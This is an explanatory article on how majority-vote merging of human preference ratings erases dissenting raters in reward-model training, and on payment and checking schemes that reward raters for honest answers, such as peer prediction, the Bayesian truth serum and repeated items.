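In every row, one in five raters preferred B, but a developer who saw only the last label count would think that almost nobody did. If a cleaning method then deletes the few remaining labels for B, the model can always fit the data slightly better by moving the scores further apart, so the gap keeps growing until the developer stops training.

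The calculation leaves out careless answers and assumes that raters are chosen independently. It also assumes that the dissenters on this pair are the same people who had trouble with the entry test, and that the model can match the label shares exactly. A real reward model may be trained on each pair only once or twice and must learn from similarities among thousands of pairs, so its reward gaps won't follow the label shares as closely.

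The experiments by Zhang, Wang and colleagues support the same conclusion. They trained one reward model on MultiPref's merged labels and another on all the separate ratings. On pairs where no rater had rejected the majority's choice, the first model gave its preferred reply an average probability of 79 percent, compared with 67 percent for the second.

### Why separate ratings still serve the majority

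Even if the developer keeps every rating, A gets the higher score. A chatbot trained only to earn the highest score will therefore offer the secular condolence to everyone, whether the gap is 1.39 or 4.60.

Developers usually soften this by penalizing the chatbot for moving too far from its earlier behavior. Under the standard form of this penalty, ideal training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(gap/β), where β is the penalty's strength. Suppose the chatbot was equally likely to write either reply before training. With a gap of 1.39 and a β of 1, it will still write B 20 percent of the time. With a β of 0.1, the odds favor A by about a million to one.

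A strong penalty wouldn't help religious users much either. The chatbot would write B for a random 20 percent of users, so most people who wanted a religious condolence would still get a secular one, and some secular users would get a religious one.

Different kinds of disagreement can also produce the same score gap. A gap of 1.39 could mean that 80 percent of people always prefer A and 20 percent always prefer B, or that everyone finds the choice close and picks A 80 percent of the time. A developer needs each rater's answers across many pairs to tell the difference.

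In practice, reward models capture disagreement poorly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that their models favored one reply about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed, even after training on all the ratings. They also tested a 2024 Skywork reward model, an earlier version of the one Liu and colleagues built. When most raters had called a pair a tie, the model still gave the reply it scored higher an average 76 percent probability of being preferred.

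Their alternative is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. The range should be wide if some people would love the reply and others would hate it. This model was better than ordinary reward models at distinguishing pairs of replies that raters disagreed about from pairs they agreed on, scoring 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the range is wide, a developer could train the chatbot to ask what kind of comfort the user would like.

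Users can also state their preference without being asked, but reward models often fail to take it into account. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 reward models on sets of four replies in different styles, with prompts written so that only one reply fit. One prompt asked for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. The best model gave the fitting reply the highest score 49 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

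When the models compared only two replies at a time, a Skywork-Reward-V2 model did best, at 70 percent. So training on heavily cleaned data doesn't necessarily make a reward model worse at following a stated preference. But AI models wrote the prompts and replies, and the preferences were mostly about style. Users may also leave out relevant details, as when someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss" without thinking to mention their religion.

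### When the majority overrules the people concerned

On some questions, the outvoted raters know the most. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argue in *When the Majority is Wrong* that members of the group an offensive post targets are usually well placed to judge whether it is harmful, because they would suffer the harm and have experience of it. But few of the raters may belong to that group. If a group makes up 10 percent of the pool and five people rate each post, its members will make up the majority of raters on fewer than 1 percent of posts.

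The researchers built a model that predicts which group a post targets, then uses raters' demographic details and their answers to a short survey about their online experiences to predict how raters from that group would score it. Its estimates of the targeted group's average rating were off by 0.59 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.76 for a model without information about the raters. It was less reliable at identifying the targets, naming exactly the right groups for 58 percent of the posts in a small test. The researchers warned against using such predictions instead of recruiting raters from these groups.

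Jury learning, a method from 2022, uses a model to predict how each rater would answer and lets the developer choose the mix of people whose predicted answers count. Munir and colleagues describe it as an alternative to majority votes, which they say usually reflect a Western, White and male perspective. A developer could compare a jury of religious people with a jury of secular ones, but would still have to decide which jury should judge a condolence.

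These methods come from work on offensive language, but *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hateful and offensive posts, draws a parallel with chatbots, warning that reward signals based on merged comparisons may encode the majority's values as if they were universal.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how chatbots change when developers merge ratings or choose between groups of raters. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate replies to prompts about gender, and raters gave the same reply different scores in 85 percent of cases. They then trained models on several versions of the ratings. Keeping every rating reduced toxic output about 53 percent more than a majority vote did.

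That is a large difference, but preserving dissent may not explain all of it. The full dataset had 5,475 toxicity ratings for 1,761 replies, so merging them left about a third as many examples to learn from. Less toxic output also doesn't necessarily mean that the model reflects minority views better. If most raters had been more sensitive to toxicity than the rest, a majority vote might have reduced toxicity more.

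The choice of raters also mattered. Models trained on liberals' ratings did 5 percentage points better on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and women's ratings led to a 3.4-point greater improvement on toxicity than men's. But people within each group disagreed a great deal about what was toxic, with alphas between 0.33 and 0.44, so a separate model for each group would still leave many of that group's members outvoted.

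## Ways to check and pay raters without rewarding guesses about others

No method of merging ratings can recover an opinion that a rater never reported. A requester can try to get honest ratings by changing how much raters earn for matching each other, or by paying the same for every answer and checking for carelessness in other ways. Researchers have worked out the first approach in much more detail, but it requires a lot from the requester and protects the most persistent dissenters least.

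### Treating an answer as a forecast

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that score each rater's answers against other raters' answers and are designed to make honesty the best strategy. In the version by Miller and colleagues, the requester works out what someone who holds the opinion a rater reports should expect another rater to say, then pays the first rater according to how well this forecast fits the other rater's answer.

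In the product example from their paper, someone who dislikes the product still sees a 54 percent chance that the next person will like it, compared with 71 percent for someone who likes it. Suppose that the payment is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the other rater's actual report. An honest report of dislike then has an expected score of

0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69,

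while false praise has an expected score of

0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75.

The requester can add a fixed amount so that nobody ends up owing money. Logarithmic scoring rewards honesty because the score is highest, on average, when the forecast equals what the person believes. Raters don't have to do this arithmetic, but they have to trust that the requester did it correctly.

Honesty has only a small advantage, 0.025 for the rater who prefers the religious condolence, B. To make honesty worth 7 cents per item, as much as misreporting was worth in the earlier example, the requester would have to multiply the scores by about $2.77. The pay for a single answer could then vary by up to $1.85 depending on one other rater's answer. Miller and colleagues suggest averaging over several other raters to reduce this risk.

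A more serious problem is that the requester has to know what raters believe. Miller and colleagues would estimate this from past ratings. If tastes differ systematically, as they do between fans of action movies and fans of romantic comedies, the requester also needs to model each type of rater. A rater who knows something the requester doesn't, such as that most people on the project are religious, may adjust their answer to correct the forecast.

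A better formula can't remove this requirement. Jurca and Faltings (2011), in *Incentives for Answering Hypothetical Questions*, prove that if raters report only an answer, no payment rule can make honesty strictly best without knowledge of their prior beliefs. Suppose Ana and Ben each start with expectations equivalent to having seen ten ratings. Ana's are split evenly between A and B, and Ben's are split six to four in favor of A. Ana then finds that she prefers A, Ben finds that he prefers B, and each counts their own view as an eleventh rating. Both now think that 6 out of 11 people prefer A, so under any payment rule they expect the same pay for the same answer. A rule that leads Ana to expect more for truthfully reporting A therefore also gives Ben a reason to lie.

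Jurca and Faltings offer a partial solution in which the requester publishes a running tally and rewards raters for moving it towards the split they believe is correct. Some individual answers are false, but the tally eventually settles on the true split. The three to five ratings per pair in a preference dataset are too few for the tally to settle.

### Asking for a prediction as well

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec of MIT published in 2004, avoids the need to know raters' beliefs by asking about them. Each person gives their own answer and estimates what share of people will give each answer. The score for an answer is

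ln(actual share / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. A second score rewards accurate predictions. An answer therefore scores well if it is more common than people predicted.

This favors honesty because people tend to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is. In the condolence example, raters who prefer the secular reply, A, should predict that 34 percent of people prefer B, while those who prefer B should predict 45 percent and so expect the first group to underestimate B. The table gives the scores when many honest raters judge the pair. The last column weights the two cases by the beliefs of a rater who prefers B, who should see a 63 percent chance that A is the favorite.

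| Report | Score if 70% prefer A | Score if 70% prefer B | Expected score for a rater who prefers B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | −0.66 | −0.17 |
| B | −0.20 | 0.53 | 0.07 |

So the rater should report B. But if A really is the favorite, which this rater thinks is more likely, those who honestly report B will score lower than those who report A. A rater who is in the minority on many pairs would earn less than the others and might start reporting the answer they expect most raters to give. If everyone already knows that the split is 70 to 30, the predictions equal the actual shares, both answers score 0, and nobody gains by being honest.

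The truth serum has changed what people report in at least one setting. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes studies in which participants reported which brand names and scientific terms they recognized, and a third of the items were invented. Participants paid by their truth serum scores claimed to recognize fewer of the invented items. This is encouraging because few people could have worked out the formula's incentives. However, claiming to recognize a nonexistent brand is an error, unlike liking the religious condolence.

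The method also costs more because it adds a question to every item and needs many raters per item. With five raters, the actual share can move only in steps of 20 percentage points.

### Paying more for a rarer match

A simpler idea is to keep paying for matches but pay more when the matching answer is rare. Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016) developed such a rule in *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum* to discourage raters from giving random answers or all giving the same one. Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014) studied the idea in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* as a remedy for biases that raters share, which a requester can't remove by collecting more ratings.

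In its simplest form, the rule pays 1 divided by the answer's prior probability if it matches a peer's answer, and nothing otherwise. The rater in the condolence example first expects a peer to say A with probability 0.62 and B with probability 0.38. After deciding that they prefer B, the rater revises these to 0.553 and 0.447. The expected payment is then 0.447/0.38, or 1.18, for honestly reporting B, and 0.553/0.62, or 0.89, for reporting A. B pays more on average, even though A is still more likely to match, because the rater's preference has raised their estimate of B above the prior probability that sets the payment.

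This advantage depends on raters learning something about other raters from their own taste. Someone who has been religious all their life, and knows roughly how many other people are, learns nothing about the other raters by preferring a religious condolence. They still think a peer will say A with probability 0.62. Both answers are then worth exactly 1.00, so the payment gives them no incentive to be honest.

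| What a rater who prefers B believes | Value of reporting A | Value of reporting B |
|---|---|---|
| Own taste lowers A's chance from 62% to 55.3% | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| Own taste reveals nothing about peers | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 70% of peers will say A, though the requester assumes 62% | 1.13 | 0.79 |

A rater in the second row loses nothing by being honest, which is an improvement on output agreement. But a rater who knows the pool better than the requester does can still gain by misreporting, as the third row shows.

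The requester's estimate also has to be fairly accurate. In this example, both kinds of rater earn more by reporting honestly only if the requester estimates A's prior probability at between 55.3 and 66.1 percent. Below that range, raters who prefer B earn more by reporting A, and above it, raters who prefer A earn more by reporting B. If the requester assumes that both replies are equally popular, the method reduces to output agreement.

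Raters could also exploit the rule together by all reporting B every time. Each match would then pay 1/0.38, or 2.63, compared with an average of about 1.11 for honest raters. Many players in the candy experiment coordinated this way even when the rarer candy paid more. Later rules therefore deduct pay when two raters' answers to different items match, so the deductions cancel the rewards if everyone always reports B.

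### Raters of different types

Most of this theory assumes that raters are alike. Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues (2020) try to avoid that assumption in *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users*. Their software collects answers to many items, groups raters who answer similarly, and estimates which pairs of answers from two groups occur together more often than by chance. It then pays raters when their answers form such a pair, even if the answers differ.

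Their example is students who grade one another's essays. One group grades accurately, another uses only the grades A and E, and a third gives good grades to bad essays and bad grades to good ones. An A from a student in the second group can earn a reward when an accurate student gave the same essay a B, or when a student in the third group gave it an E. Similarly, a rater who reliably prefers short replies could earn money for honest answers even when the other raters in the pool prefer long ones.

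Grouping raters keeps the amount of data manageable, because the software doesn't have to estimate how every rater relates to every other. In eight datasets from crowdsourcing platforms, a few groups described the raters well enough to keep the resulting errors small. The guarantee is only approximate, though, so raters may still gain slightly by misreporting.

The method also treats all of a rater's items as interchangeable. A religious rater may agree with the others about recipes and computer code but disagree about grief. This rater's answers would tend to match the majority's over the whole project, so the rater would earn more by reporting the majority answer even on the grief pairs. To prevent this, the requester would have to score each topic separately and collect enough ratings on each.

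### Paying for comparisons

Chen and colleagues designed their rule for comparisons, where items are clearly not interchangeable. The rule uses a third reply, C, such as a condolence with practical advice about finding a counselor. One rater compares A with B, a second compares C with B, and a third compares C with A. If the first rater prefers A to B, this suggests A is strong and B is weak, so C should beat B more often than it beats A.

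If the first rater reports preferring A to B, they earn a bonus of 2 when the second rater prefers C to B and the third prefers A to C. They pay a penalty of 2 when the second prefers B to C and the third prefers C to A. Otherwise the payment is zero. If the first rater reports preferring B, the bonus and penalty are swapped. Each rater judges only one pair, and nobody gains if everyone answers at random. The requester may need up to six times as many comparisons, because each pair needs two others to go with it.

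The rule works if the first rater's taste helps predict the others' tastes. Suppose a religious rater knows that in this pool C beats B 70 percent of the time but beats A only 40 percent. Reporting A is then worth 0.6 on average, and honestly reporting B is worth −0.6. This is the phone buyer's problem that Chen and colleagues describe. A rater who knows that their taste is unusual faces it on every pair where that taste affects their answer.

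The researchers tested the rule on an existing dataset in which people had ranked ten kinds of sushi. They calculated what 249 of these people would have earned, and more than 75 percent had a positive average payment for their real preferences, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. The researchers had deliberately chosen a fairly uniform group. All were women aged 30 to 49 who had taken more than five minutes over their rankings, and most had grown up in the same part of Japan. The rule still held up in additional tests with less similar people. But the researchers compared honesty only with random answers. They didn't test whether someone with unusual tastes would have earned more by naming the popular sushi, as a conforming rater would.

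A second version of the rule pays people for agreeing with a friend and penalizes them for agreeing with a stranger. On data from the music site Last.fm, 76 percent of people would have earned a positive amount for honestly reporting whether they listened to Lady Gaga, although only about a third of them listened to her. Comparing a religious rater with other religious raters could protect dissent in a similar way, but requesters rarely know which raters are alike.

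Nobody was paid in either test. Researchers have also recently tried peer prediction on language models, but no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have used it to pay people for comparing chatbot replies.

### Asking the same rater twice

A requester can avoid comparing people altogether by showing a rater some of the same items again. *How Humans Help LLMs* proposes this for preference data. In its model, a rater pays attention to a share *η* of the items and tosses a coin for the rest. Even an attentive rater will sometimes change their mind, to a degree that depends on a number *δ* between 0 and 1. The chance that the rater gives the same answer twice is

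1/2 + *η*(1 − *δ*)/2.

When a question is repeated, an attentive rater whose judgment doesn't change gives the same answer every time, whatever the other raters think, while someone who always tosses a coin does so half the time. A religious rater who chooses the religious condolence both times therefore passes.

The paper compares using repeated items with having an expert inspect a rater's work. It estimates that on three of four preference datasets, even an ideal expert would need to inspect 100 to 500 ratings per rater, because most pairs are close calls. If raters produce a thousand ratings a week and the company checks them weekly, it could just as well hire the experts to do the rating. In the paper's calculations, using repeated items requires fewer inspections over a wide range of conditions.

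Those calculations use assumed values of *δ*. The paper predicts that *δ* will be reasonably small, but the little evidence there is suggests otherwise. The ten people who repeated comparisons for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* made the same choice only 68 percent of the time. If they were all paying attention, *δ* was 0.64. The next table gives estimates of how many repeats a requester needs to catch 80 percent of careless raters while wrongly flagging 5 percent of attentive ones.

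| How often an attentive rater repeats an answer | Repeats needed to catch someone who always tosses a coin | Repeats needed to catch someone who tosses a coin on a fifth of the items |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | about 55 |
| 68% | about 44 | more than 1,000 |

Repeats can therefore expose a rater who never reads, but they are unlikely to reveal a good rater who is tiring. The requester can make repeats more informative by choosing pairs on which the rater first called one reply much better, since people changed their minds less often about those. A longer gap between the two showings also makes it harder to answer from memory.

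The model leaves out raters who are careless in a consistent way. Someone who always picks the longer reply will pass every time. Someone who always picks the reply on the left will also pass, unless the requester swaps the two sides the second time. That rater will then contradict themselves on every repeat. A rater who pastes each pair into a chatbot will probably pass too.

Paying for consistency could make this worse, because a simple rule is easier to follow twice than an honest preference. If the requester still wants to pay for it, pay that rises steadily with the number of consistent answers is better than a single bonus at a threshold, according to the paper. Going from 10 repeats to 100 reduces the requester's loss from being unable to observe effort by a factor of 10 with steadily rising pay, but only by about 4.5 with the bonus. With the bonus, the loss falls at the same slow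 rate as it does with gold questions.

### Flat pay, with checks for care

The simplest way to stop rewarding guesses about others is to pay the same for every answer. Jurca and Faltings note that honesty is then still an equilibrium, though a weak one, since raters neither gain nor lose by telling the truth. Even a slight dislike of misreporting should be enough to keep them honest. This may be why most of the candy players on flat pay stayed honest.

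Since flat pay doesn't reward reading either, the requester has to check for it, and the checks should resemble the real task. Some requesters ask questions such as what the third word on the page is, but a rater can easily recognize these, answer them correctly and click through everything else. Pairs in which only one reply is relevant to the prompt are harder to recognize as checks, and they don't penalize raters for their taste. If a rater judges 100 ordinary pairs, adding ten of these checks and ten repeated pairs with the replies swapped would raise the cost by a fifth.

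### Asking for a reason

Raters can also show that they have read an item by quoting from it. *Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016) tested this on Mechanical Turk with 700 web pages. For each version of the task, five raters judged how relevant each page was to a search. In one version, they also had to copy two or three sentences from the page that supported their judgment. The researchers compared the answers with those of trained judges.

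| | Judgment only | Judgment with a quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one rater | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of five raters combined | 86% | 92% |
| Agreement between raters (kappa) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Average time, experienced raters | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

These figures ignore what raters quoted, so the improvement came from asking for quotations. Asking also added very little time, but the times are for the 8 percent of raters who completed at least 20 tasks and supplied about half of the judgments. Newcomers took longer on both versions. An earlier study of movie reviews found that marking the supporting words doubled the time.

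Quotations are easier to check than free comments because software can confirm that the quoted sentences appear in the text. But raters can now have a chatbot pick the quotation, so a requester may also need to show some raters their own reasons again later, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did.

It's less clear how requiring quotations affects honest dissent. A rater who prefers the religious condolence can quote its sentence about faith to prove they read it. But a rater who privately prefers it and reports preferring A, the secular reply, can quote that reply just as easily. Having to justify an answer may also push people towards whichever one is easier to defend. Agreement and accuracy rose together on a question of relevance, but on a question of taste, higher agreement alone could mean that fewer raters are reporting their real preferences.

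Two extensions of the method are riskier when raters are giving opinions. McDonnell and colleagues raised the accuracy of five raters to 96 percent by discarding judgments whose quotations had little in common with the others'. Applied to the condolences, this would filter for agreement, and the first judgment discarded would be that of the person who quoted the line about faith. They also had other raters review the first rater's judgment and quotation. Reviewers corrected 82 percent of the mistakes and introduced none, but seeing someone else's opinion before giving one's own tends to produce conformity.

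Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, point out that raters can also use written reasons to defend an unusual answer or expose a mistake in the answer key. In the team's own pilot study, raters agreed with one another and with one of the researchers, but not with the official answers. The researchers never found out why and switched to another dataset. Written reasons for the official answers might have explained the disagreement. Kutlu and colleagues think reasons could be especially valuable for subjective tasks, but left testing this to future work.

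### Two questions instead of one

A rater who gives the expected majority answer is predicting other raters' preferences, which is reasonable to ask about but isn't what the requester asked. The requester can ask separately which reply the rater personally prefers and what percentage of other raters will prefer each reply. With flat pay for the first answer, the requester can reward accuracy on the second without distorting the first.

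For example, the second question could pay 20 cents × (1 − (*f* − *s*)²), where *f* is the rater's forecast and *s* is the share of other raters who say they prefer A. The rater who prefers B earns the most on average by forecasting 55.3 percent, and loses no pay for preferring B.

Paying for forecasts also gives raters some reason to read the replies. If one of two replies is obviously off topic, a rater who has read them earns about 20 cents, while one who hasn't can only forecast 50 percent and earns 15 cents. But on the condolences, a rater who can see at a glance which reply is secular gains less than a tenth of a cent by also considering their own reaction. So the requester still needs separate checks that raters are careful on contested pairs.

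Comparing forecasts with preferences can also reveal what raters know. According to MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* page, people's predictions reveal their knowledge of what others know, and researchers have applied the idea to medical diagnoses, chess and art. Suppose 35 percent of raters notice a factual error in a reply. Knowing it is easy to miss, they predict that 30 percent will report it, while the others predict 5 percent. The average prediction is about 14 percent, so reports of the error are much more common than predicted, which suggests that the minority has found a real error. In the condolence example, the same pattern would mean only that religious preferences are more common than people thought.

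The second question takes time, and thinking about what others prefer may influence the first answer. The requester should therefore ask for the rater's own view first and could ask for forecasts on only a sample of items. Raters also have to believe that nobody will score their own view, which they may doubt if they have previously lost money for disagreeing.

### Rejecting only for carelessness

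Whatever the requester pays, some work will deserve rejection. A fair rule would reject a rater only for multiple signs of carelessness, and only signs that don't depend on other raters' answers, such as impossible speed. If a careful rater has a 5 percent chance of failing each of three independent checks, rejecting anyone who fails even one will remove 14 percent of careful raters, while rejecting only those who fail at least two will remove 0.7 percent.

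The rater should learn the reason for a decision and be able to appeal to someone who didn't make it. This is practical even on a large platform. Kutlu and colleagues report that Figure Eight (formerly CrowdFlower) encouraged requesters to write a reason for each gold answer and let workers contest it.

These methods work better if raters know what the requester wants. If the task is to apply a rule, the requester should explain the rule and tell raters that personal opinions don't count. If the task is to express a preference, the requester should tell them that, and promise that nobody will lose pay or access to work for disagreeing with others. The requester has to keep this promise, because raters who find out it is false will give the answers they expect to be paid for. A project that needs both kinds of judgment should ask for them in separate tasks.

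### Matching the check to the task

The table lists a reasonable choice for each kind of task, based on the evidence so far. Peer prediction appears only once because its assumptions rarely hold for preference data.

| Task | How to pay and check | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that most careful raters can find, such as whether a photo shows a pedestrian | Gold questions, or a bonus for agreement | Mistakes that most raters share |
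| A fact that few raters notice, such as a subtle error in a reply | Flat pay, a quotation as evidence, and forecasts of what others will report | Errors that nobody notices, and confident false alarms |
| Applying a detailed rule, such as a content policy | Gold questions with written reasons and a right of appeal | Flaws in the rule, and in key answers that nobody contests |
| Many similar judgments without an answer key, by raters with similar tastes | Peer prediction that deducts for matches between different items | Misreporting by raters who know that their views are unusual |
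| A personal preference between two replies | Flat pay, relevance checks, and repeats with the sides swapped | Raters who always pick the longer reply or ask a chatbot |
| A preference that divides known groups | The same, with enough raters from each group and a separate question about the expected majority | Dissenters within each group who are too few to show up, and people who never joined |
| A forecast of what most people will like | Pay for accurate forecasts | Careful-looking guesses from people who didn't read the replies |
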